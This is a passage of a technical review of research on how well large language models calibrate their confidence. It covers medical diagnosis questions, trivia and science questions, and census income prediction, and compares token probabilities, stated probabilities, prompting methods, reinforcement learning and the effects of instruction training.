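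$$P(\text{burnout}) = 0.18 \times 0.08 + 0.82 \times 0.16 \approx 14.6\%$$

$$P(\text{anxiety}) = 0.18 \times 0.13 + 0.82 \times 0.10 \approx 10.5\%$$

The model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the probability of anxiety, giving the right option a token probability of 99.96%. Mondal and colleagues then had it complete a sentence naming the worker's most likely condition. It gave "anxiety" a token probability of 99.08%, although burnout was more likely. It then calculated the probabilities of anxiety and burnout correctly, but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

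The sentence in this example had to be completed with the most likely condition, so a perfect model would have given "burnout" a probability of nearly 100%. The high number is therefore not a mistake in itself. A token probability for a diagnosis can reflect how likely the word is to come next in the sentence, rather than how likely the patient is to have the disease.

The ten open models in the study often failed in the same way. They generally answered the multiple-choice questions about such statistics correctly, but rarely favoured the most likely diagnosis when completing the text. The two tasks differed in that one involved the probability of a single condition and the other a comparison of several. The models also had to name the diagnosis before writing any calculation, so reasoning first might have helped.

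Mondal and colleagues' dice experiments avoid the problem with "most likely". Given a sentence describing one roll of a fair die, a model should assign each number a probability of one in six, and Llama-3.3-70B came close. When the text also mentioned the result of an earlier roll, the model's probabilities shifted towards or away from that number, even though the rolls were independent. Adding a disease's prevalence to the prompt may therefore correct token probabilities less reliably than adjusting them with local patients' outcomes, as Lee and colleagues did.

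## Patient cases with missing, conflicting or misleading information

An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it, and Gao and colleagues gave their models a fixed set of hospital measurements for each patient. Early in a real consultation, a doctor may know only that the patient is tired or has stomach pain. With so little information, a model's confidence should fall by about as much as its chance of being right does. When researchers withheld parts of a case, some models lowered their confidence, but often by the wrong amount.

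### Warnings and missing options

Tahermazandarani and colleagues ran two tests with five models and 500 questions from MedMCQA. In the first, they left each question unchanged but added a warning of varying strength. The mildest version stated that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest stated that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure. In the second test, they replaced the right option with "insufficient information" and counted that choice as correct.

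| Model | Accuracy, no warning → strongest | Stated confidence, no warning → strongest | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
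| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

In the first test, the warnings removed no information from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model would have kept about the same confidence. The result therefore does not support Tahermazandarani and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to respond to uncertainty. The main problem was that four of the five models were overconfident with or without a warning. The fifth, GPT-5, was slightly underconfident throughout.

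The averages also understate the warnings' effect on some models. Without a warning, GPT-4o-mini gave 84% of its wrong answers a confidence above 80%. With the strongest warning, it did so for 51%. Its average confidence fell by only 4 points, however, so it may have moved many ratings from just above 80% to just below.

The second test is harder, but it doesn't remove any facts about the patient either. A doctor could still work out the right answer and notice that it isn't listed, so "insufficient information" is an odd description of the situation. A model trained on questions that always have an answer might pick the next best option, as Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest.

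GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell by 12 points from the original questions. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B became more confident when the right option was missing. GPT-5 gave a confidence above 80% to about 23% of its wrong answers, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and nearly all for Mistral-7B. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) treats recognising a missing answer and giving lower confidence to wrong answers as separate abilities, which would fit GPT-5's results.

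When a model answers "insufficient information", it isn't clear what its confidence refers to. GPT-5's ECE in this test was 0.600, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.499. ECE can exceed this gap only if some groups of answers were right more often than their confidence indicated. GPT-5 may sometimes have correctly chosen "insufficient information" but given a low confidence to express doubt about the diagnosis.

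*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain made them more uncertain and led to safer abstention. The option had far more effect than altering the question, while larger models and more advanced prompts helped little. Highly accurate models still often failed to abstain when they were uncertain.

### Cases with parts withheld

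Ren and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 a single sentence or exchange from each patient case, then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of it, and asked for a diagnosis each time. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the amount of information provided.

GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose with its accuracy. Across the six levels of information, the correlation between the two was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. This is good evidence that stated confidence can respond to missing information, but it doesn't show that the stated probabilities were accurate. For example, the correlation could be 1 even if confidence rose from 80% to 90% while accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1's stated confidence was also only modestly better than chance at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, with a correctness AUROC of 0.68 at best.

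Agreement between repeated replies was less reliably correlated with accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was 0.83 on the MedQA cases but 0.11 on the synthetic patients of DDXPlus. Ren and colleagues explain how agreement can stay high when a case contains little information. If the only symptom is a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model may answer flu every time because flu is the most familiar.

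Llama-3.1's stated confidence also varied when the model received no new information. When Ren and colleagues added reworded copies of one or two exchanges to a case, stated confidence in a typical case varied by about 48% of its average value, compared with 15% for the average token probability.

They also used confidence to decide when a model should stop questioning a simulated patient and give a diagnosis. With average token probability as the confidence measure, the model stopped after about 5 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With stated confidence, it continued for about 25 utterances and was right 36% of the time. These results depend partly on the confidence threshold for stopping, but they illustrate how premature confidence can lead to more wrong diagnoses.

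Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, withheld whole sections of a case, such as the physical examination or the imaging. They had each model answer every version ten times to measure how often it was right. Separately, they asked the model whether the information was sufficient to answer correctly, and used the token probability of "sufficient" as its confidence before answering.

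One of their examples is a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after Li and colleagues trained it to predict its own success rate.

| Information shown | Right answers out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
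| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

The untrained model was almost certain from the start, even though only the biopsy settles the diagnosis. It was overconfident on every dataset in the study. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6, were underconfident on every dataset with the same prompt, so missing information doesn't always produce overconfidence.

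Li and colleagues also measured whether confidence and success changed together when a model saw more of the same case. For the four untrained models, the correlation between the two changes was 0.25 to 0.35 on real emergency admissions and 0.37 to 0.45 on exam cases. The correlations for admissions may be low partly because the success rate often changed little. For Kimi K2.6, it differed by at most 0.1 in about three quarters of the pairs of case versions.

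Training raised the correlations to between 0.39 and 0.63, but the benefit didn't fully carry over to new kinds of cases. Training Qwen3.5-9B on exam cases improved its ranking of the emergency admissions but worsened its Brier score on them from 0.124 to 0.167.

In another test, script concordance, the test-taker judges how a new fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a set of 750 such questions. Models often did worse than senior residents on this set. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. More reasoning didn't necessarily help. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o.

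### Questions that punish habit

A case can also contain enough information but point towards the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar pattern suggests an answer that another detail rules out. One question describes a patient with no brain who takes a blood thinner, which often suggests a brain haemorrhage. GPT-4o still considered a haemorrhage possible. On another question, o1 claimed that blood pressure could be measured on the forehead. Just over half of the questions included an option to seek more information.

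On these cases, DeepSeek-R1 got 52% right, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. All four models were overconfident, and smaller models were more overconfident. The models had much better accuracy and Brier scores on ordinary questions about clinical knowledge.

Confidence here means agreement among fifteen runs, not a stated or token probability. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of zero where possible, which probably increased agreement. The models often repeated the same mistake, but the result can't show what probability they would have stated.

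On 20 questions, most of the five physicians were misled too. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of these questions correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs, and eight of them correctly in at most four runs. Kim and colleagues don't report the physicians' confidence, so we can't tell from the study whether the physicians were less overconfident than the models.

Kim and colleagues chose agreement because it had worked better than the alternatives in earlier medical tests. In 2024, researchers gave open-ended patient scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and physicians graded the answers. The confidence the models stated was almost always too high. Comparing the meaning of fifteen replies separated right answers from wrong ones best, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, but it was badly calibrated because its values bunched between 0.8 and 1. Counting the replies that gave the same answer was better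 calibrated and separated them nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74.

One exception was Llama 3, for which stated confidence indicated which diagnoses were right better than the other measures did. Nearly all the measures worked less well for choosing treatments than for diagnosis.

### An underconfident model with a weak spot

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble adjusting their confidence and recognising when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) disputes the broader idea that models' confidence is uninformative.

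Nazzal wrote 45 short cases in which a model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. The cases ranged from strong evidence for one to strong evidence for the other. Some were clear, some contained conflicting clues, and some lacked information such as a relative's account or cognitive test results. Nazzal gave each case to the main model, gpt-4.1-nano, with three different prompts.

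Nine of the 45 cases were deliberately undecidable. On the other 36, the model was right in 93.5% of trials, but its stated confidence averaged only 78.4%. In most conditions it made no mistakes and its confidence was between about 70% and 85%. Its correctness AUROC was 0.876, but this is based on only seven errors. The table below, calculated from Nazzal's published results, excludes the undecidable cases.

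| Information | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 84% |
| Conflicting | 86% | 78% |
| Missing | 94% | 73% |

Confidence fell most when information was missing, but accuracy fell most when clues conflicted. After Nazzal adjusted for how strongly each case's evidence favoured one diagnosis, missing information still lowered confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had no clear effect. The 6-point drop for conflicting cases in the table probably reflects their weaker overall evidence.

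Five of the seven errors came from one test condition, in which moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression. Accuracy there was 44.4%, but average confidence was 72.8%. The model was still slightly less confident in its wrong answers (70.0%) than in its right ones (76.3%).

That condition had only nine trials, with three prompts for each of three cases. If the model's true accuracy on such cases were 73%, matching its confidence, it would still get four or fewer right out of nine about 7% of the time. Even that calculation assumes the trials are independent, but repeated versions of the same case are not. This was also the worst of twelve conditions, so it may look bad partly by chance.

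This weakness may be real, because the other two errors were also in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease, and the model leaned towards depression when the evidence was balanced. Nazzal's results justify testing many more such cases, but they can't show how often the model fails on them.

Nazzal's answer key came from the weights he had assigned to each clue, so every case had a definite answer. GPT-5.5 got every case right with an average confidence of 78.6%, which makes it underconfident by this key. But the outcomes of real cases like these are uncertain, so 80% could be a sensible estimate. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether the general underconfidence would extend to real patients.

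The standard calibration measure, expected calibration error (ECE), did not reveal this weakness. ECE was 0.151, equal to average accuracy minus average confidence, so the model wasn't overconfident in any confidence bin. ECE doesn't separate cases by type, so the errors were grouped with correct answers from easier cases that had similar confidence.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer on a 1,000-question exam. It correctly answers 95% of the 900 routine questions and 45% of the 100 questions about cases with conflicting evidence. Its overall accuracy is 90% and its expected calibration error is zero, yet it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the difficult cases. The low calibration error that Bentegeac and colleagues found for GPT-4o on licensing questions therefore can't rule out serious overconfidence on a particular kind of patient.

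## Trivia, science and exam questions: changing how the probability is asked for

Studies of medical exams generally favour token probabilities over stated ones. For general questions, the influential paper *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the opposite. The probabilities that chatbots of the time stated were usually better calibrated than those estimated from how often they gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The improvement depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request.

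### One guess or four

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 TriviaQA questions written by trivia enthusiasts, 1,000 SciQ science exam questions, and the 817 TruthfulQA questions, which test whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models wrote short answers without seeing any options, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

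Many of these models' interfaces didn't return token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and instead used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They compared this share with the probabilities that models stated in response to two prompts. One prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct. The other asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability.

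| ECE: agreement / one guess / four guesses | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
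| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With one guess, the stated probability had a lower ECE than agreement in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but outside TriviaQA the improvement was usually small. Asking for four guesses made a much bigger difference. On the science questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 for agreement, 0.201 with one guess and 0.056 with four. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where experiments had found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. It is unclear from their description whether they squared the gap in each bin, so these figures may not be comparable with ECEs from other studies.

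Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects. When GPT-3.5 gave its guess first and its probability in a second message, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't noticeably help. Phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people, worked about as well as percentages. Stated confidence can also depend on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own.

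### Why the medical studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Tian and colleagues mainly compared calibration, while the clearest advantage of token probabilities on medical exams was in separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. On this measure, which reflects both accuracy and ranking, the stated probability with one guess beat agreement in only 8 of 15 comparisons, so the stated probability's advantage was mostly in calibration.

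This can't be the whole explanation, because Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probabilities were also better calibrated in most of their models. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation either, since both studies included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A more important difference is how the two studies got their token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues read the probability of a single answer letter, while Tian and colleagues counted repeated answers to a prompt that asked for the "most likely guess". A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same answer every time, so its measured probability would be 100% even if it assigned that answer a 60% chance of being right. The model would then look badly overconfident.

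The sampling settings may have added to the problem for the Claude models. The researchers used a top-p filter of 0.7, so if an answer's first token had a probability above 70%, every reply would begin with it. Drawing only ten replies also makes the estimate coarse, but drawing twenty for GPT-3.5 didn't meaningfully improve its calibration.

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tested four open models on MedQA, the source of Bentegeac and colleagues' US questions, and had them reason before answering. Token probabilities had a correctness AUROC of 0.665 to 0.697, barely better than the 0.656 to 0.679 for stated probabilities. The stated probabilities had a lower ECE in three of the four models and almost the same ECE in the other. The large advantage of token probabilities on medical exams therefore seems to depend on measuring the answer letter's probability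 before the model writes any reasoning.

### Do models copy the way people express confidence?

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, including arithmetic, common sense and law, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most stated values were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.520 for GPT-3 and 0.180 for GPT-4. The average AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers improved less, from 0.513 to 0.627.

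*Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that newer models still tend to give a few round numbers as confidence scores, and that a scale of 0 to 20 works better than the usual 0 to 100. On a scale of 60 to 100, the models' scores still clustered near the top.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people talk about confidence. They cite *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), in which Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto counted percentages in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The counts peaked at multiples of five and ten, especially at 50%, 95% and 100%. Many of these percentages probably don't express how sure a writer is, as in "95% confidence interval" or "100% organic". Still, the counts make imitation a plausible explanation for the models' round numbers.

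They are much weaker evidence that imitation makes models' stated probabilities too high. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in questions and answers from the same collection. Only 3 expressed complete certainty, while 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". On the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" were less than half as common in answers as in questions, while phrases such as "maybe it's" were about twice as common. A model that simply copied the people who answer questions there would express more doubt.

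Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested the imitation explanation more directly, mainly on OLMo models, whose training text is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then estimated each document's influence by comparing gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should make the other more likely.

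The researchers paired every document about the question's subject with every document about confidence, and counted how often each kind had more influence. For OLMo2-13B, the subject documents had more influence 0.78 times as often as the confidence documents, or in about 44% of pairs. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. The larger model therefore seemed to rely more on generic text about confidence, but the two smaller ones didn't.

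The method also makes these ratios hard to interpret. When Xia and colleagues left the stated probability out of the calculation, the three ratios became 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the ratios mostly reflect the question, answer and prompt, and depend little on whether the model wrote 60% or 95%. Xia and colleagues also retrieved documents by matching words, so they could have missed influential text that used different words.

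People's own confidence is another reason to doubt that imitation fully explains the models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models and online participants on yes-or-no questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. People got 66% right and estimated 70%. GPT-4o got 63% right with an average confidence of 94%, and o1 got 73% right with 95%. People were about as overconfident as GPT-4o when completely certain, but they were much better at recognising when they were unsure. Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by roughly 6 to 7 percentage points, but it also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 if they saw the model's confidence too.

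### A probability for every option

Since asking for several guesses helped, a possible next step is to ask about every possible answer. Wang and colleagues told models to reason step by step and then give each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to exactly 1. The option with the highest probability counted as the answer. For open questions, the model listed up to four candidates and also gave a probability to "None of the above", to cover answers it hadn't listed.

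In one of their examples, a model answered a multiple-choice question about advertising rules. When asked for a single probability, it gave its chosen option 98%. When asked for two guesses, it gave the same option 95% and another 35%, although they couldn't both be right. With the new prompt, it first gave its top option 60%, but its probabilities added up to 115%, so it reduced those of the least likely options. Its final answer was the same as before, but with a probability of 60%.

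A similar prompt made GPT-4o underconfident in Omar and colleagues' study, and the results for GPT-4.1 help explain when such a prompt is useful. Wang and colleagues didn't train GPT-4.1, so only the prompt varied. They tested the model on up to 1,000 questions each from MedQA and MedXpertQA, a much harder medical exam. For the last row of the table, the researchers divided the probabilities by their total themselves.

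| Prompt | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA ECE | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 93.6% | 0.053 | 0.679 | 41.7% | 0.564 | 0.551 |
| Two guesses | 93.9% | 0.041 | 0.822 | 40.4% | 0.402 | 0.583 |
| Every option, total of 1 | 94.0% | 0.073 | 0.812 | 40.0% | 0.290 | 0.656 |
| Every option, no required total | 92.8% | 0.032 | 0.790 | 38.8% | 0.472 | 0.558 |
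| Every option, divided by total afterwards | 92.8% | 0.084 | 0.832 | 38.8% | 0.115 | 0.641 |

A low ECE on an easy test doesn't show that a model can tell when it might be wrong. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.073 on MedQA, but a model that got 94% right and stated 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.060. Xiong and colleagues found this on school arithmetic problems, where GPT-4 got 93.6% right and had an ECE of 0.064 because it stated 100% for every answer.

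At this accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.060 to the ECE, so with an ECE of 0.073, GPT-4.1 must have been underconfident on at least some groups of MedQA answers. On MedXpertQA, it was substantially overconfident with the same prompt.

The ECEs also give a rough idea of how much GPT-4.1's confidence changed between the two exams. If it was overconfident at every level when asked for a single probability, its average confidence was 98.9% on MedQA and 98.1% on MedXpertQA, a drop of less than one point, while its accuracy fell by 52 points. When it was asked for a probability for every option, its average confidence fell from about 87% to 69%, assuming it was underconfident throughout on MedQA and overconfident throughout on MedXpertQA. This larger drop is a much better adjustment to the harder questions, but it is still far too small.

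The new prompt also improved the AUROC on both exams, so it did more than lower all the probabilities. On MedXpertQA, GPT-4.1's probabilities contained some useful information about which answers were right, but they were still so high that their Brier score was 0.309, worse than the 0.24 from giving every answer a probability of 40%.

### What the required total does

Removing the required total improved GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.073 to 0.032 on MedQA but worsened it from 0.290 to 0.472 on MedXpertQA. This is likely because the required total lowers the probabilities, which helps when they are much too high, but GPT-4.1's had little room to be too high on MedQA. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a weaker model that got only 76% right on MedQA, removing it raised the ECE on that exam from 0.044 to 0.180.

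The rule also helped separate right answers from wrong ones on the harder exam, where GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.656 to 0.558 without it. Dividing the probabilities by their total afterwards recovered most of the loss. For example, a model might give its top option 80% on two questions, while the other options total 20% on the first and 120% on the second. Dividing by the total leaves the first answer at 80% but lowers the second to 40%, which reflects its stronger alternatives.

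This division reduced GPT-4.1's ECE on MedXpertQA to 0.115, which was lower than when the model had to make the probabilities add up itself. But it increased the ECE on MedQA to 0.084, so a hospital would need to know how hard its questions were before choosing between the two methods.

The "None of the above" option also mattered for open questions. Without it, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ECE rose from 0.322 to 0.594 on HotpotQA, a set of general questions that require combining several facts. A model that can produce only one or two candidates then has to assign them 100% in total, even if they are unlikely.

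The method works poorly when a problem doesn't suggest several plausible answers. On olympiad mathematics problems, it lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305, compared with asking for a single probability.

### Training the model to state better probabilities

Wang and colleagues also trained three small open models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better replies. In each round, the model answers 512 questions eight times each. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the probability stated for that answer, the reward is

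$$r = y - (c-y)^2$$

A right answer given a 90% probability scores 0.99, while a wrong one scores −0.81 at 90% and −0.04 at 20%. If the probabilities don't add up to 1, the reward is −1 regardless of the answer. Training makes replies that scored above the average for their question more likely, and those below it less likely.

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer, so the expected reward is highest when the stated probability equals $q$, the true chance that the answer is right. That reward is then $q^2$, so the model can also raise it by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

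Training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's AUROC on MedQA from 0.672 to 0.763 and lowered its ECE, which was already low, from 0.044 to 0.038. Training had little effect on MedXpertQA, where the model was much worse calibrated. ECE fell only from 0.472 to 0.451, and AUROC dropped from 0.564 to 0.551. The trained model got only 20% of the MedXpertQA questions right, so its probabilities were still much too high.

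### Well-known wrong answers

The way researchers ask for a probability can't explain why a model is more confident in some wrong answers than others. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are more confident in an answer if it is widely mentioned. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, but left three of the models out of the basketball questions because those models got so few right. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, not as a number stated by the model.

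The researchers couldn't see the models' training text, so they used Wikipedia as a substitute. They measured the popularity of a person or place by how many language editions had a page on that person or place. They also counted the documents in their copy of Wikipedia that mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question, such as a director and a film.

To separate the effects, they calculated partial rank correlations. These show whether confidence tends to rise with one measure when the others stay the same.

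| Correlation with confidence, wrong answers only | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), documents mentioning both | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B, documents mentioning both | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, documents mentioning both | 0.23 | 0.24 | not tested |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), popularity of the answer | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, popularity of the answer | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
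| Qwen2.5-32B, popularity of the answer | 0.24 | 0.19 | not tested |

For films and songs, all six models were more confident in a wrong answer when more documents mentioned it together with the subject of the question. This link was no weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest. It was absent for basketball, possibly because few documents mention both a player and a city. The answer's popularity alone had a less consistent effect.

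Ni and colleagues also argue that when models lack the correct answer, they tend to give a more popular one. ChatGPT's results support this for basketball, where its wrong answers had pages in a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct answers. The film results show the opposite, with a median of 5 for the directors it wrongly named and 21 for the correct ones.

Even the stronger correlations don't prove that frequent mentions cause overconfidence. Wikipedia is only a rough guide to the models' training data, and some other property of the questions could affect both measures. A well-calibrated model might also show the same correlation, because right answers appear alongside the subject more often than wrong ones, so it can be reasonable to give more confidence to answers that often appear there. The correlation can help explain which wrong answers get the most confidence,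 but it doesn't explain why confidence is too high overall.

The researchers' correction of the probabilities supports this distinction. They trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right. When the network used only the model's original confidence, it reduced the average ECE from 0.356 to 0.052 and left the AUROC at 0.84. Adding the number of documents that mentioned both the answer and the subject lowered the ECE only slightly more, to 0.050, but raised the AUROC to 0.877. Information about popularity helped to identify wrong answers, while ordinary recalibration accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the probabilities. To test whether frequent mentions cause the extra confidence, researchers would need to change how often a wrong answer appears in a model's training text and then measure the model's confidence again.

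## The same models before and after instruction training

Nearly every model discussed so far had been through instruction tuning, and usually preference training as well. Researchers test whether this later training causes overconfidence by comparing the finished models with their base models. Two such comparisons found that later training usually made token probabilities more extreme, even when the answers improved little or not at all.

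### Early evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities of the largest models were well calibrated, even on questions about common misconceptions, but only when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

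In a quick extra experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of these models that had been trained with RLHF. Calibration looked very poor, but dividing the scores by 2.5, a form of the temperature scaling described earlier, largely corrected it on three different tests. This suggests that RLHF had roughly multiplied the differences between the options' scores by 2.5. With two options, that would turn a probability of 70% into 89%, and 90% into 99.6%. Dividing every score by the same number can't add information about individual questions, so any information in the corrected probabilities was still there after RLHF.

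OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same pattern. The base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and later training significantly reduced its calibration. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, adds that RLHF did not improve the model's exam results, so better answers couldn't have justified higher confidence.

By September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) could treat it as established that later training harms calibration. It attributes this to developers training models for what they measure, which usually doesn't include calibration.

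### Predicting incomes that the facts don't settle

Cruz and colleagues tested this claim with their census questions, where, unlike on an exam, greater knowledge can't justify near-certainty. They used eight pairs of base and tuned models, plus GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version.

The main task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The prompt lists ten facts about the person, including education, occupation and weekly working hours, and labels the answers A and B. Cruz and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities of the two letters to total 100% and averaged them over both orders of the options. They did this for 160,000 people from the 2018 survey, 37% of whom earned more than $50,000.

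For comparison, an XGBoost classifier trained on 1.5 million other people was almost perfectly calibrated but only 82% accurate. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if this classifier is close to the best possible with these ten facts, any model given the same facts is overconfident when its average confidence is much above 82%.

Llama 3 70B exceeded that limit after tuning. The base model was 70% accurate and underconfident by 7 points, so its confidence averaged about 63%. The tuned model was 69% accurate and overconfident by 22 points, so its confidence averaged about 91%. Confidence rose by about 28 points, but the model was no better at predicting incomes, with an outcome AUROC of 0.86 both before and after tuning.

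| Income task | ECE, token: base → tuned | Outcome AUROC, token: base → tuned | ECE, stated: tuned | Outcome AUROC, stated: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
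| Mistral 7B | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | no base version | 0.85 (tuned) | 0.05 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o mini's ECE for token probabilities was 0.24.

The tuned Gemma models gave everyone a high probability of earning more than $50,000, but 63% of people did not earn that much. Yet Gemma 7B's AUROC rose to 0.84, meaning that the small differences between its probabilities still separated higher earners from lower earners quite well.

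Without the two Gemma pairs, the average ECE rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. The base models were also badly calibrated, but they gave almost everybody a probability around 50%, while the tuned models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. ECE doesn't distinguish between these two errors, so it understates how much instruction training changed the probabilities.

Cruz and colleagues conclude that base models consistently overstate uncertainty, which is true of how closely the models' probabilities bunch together, but at least one base model was overconfident. The base version of Llama 3 8B was only 38% accurate, apparently because it gave nearly everyone a probability slightly above 50%. Confidence in the likelier of two options is always at least 50%, so the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 12 points.

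Base models were well calibrated on exams but not on this task, possibly because exam questions followed by their answers are common online, while lists of survey facts followed by an income bracket are rare. Predicting ordinary text would then teach a model much less about how often people who fit such descriptions have high incomes.

### Fewer facts and other outcomes

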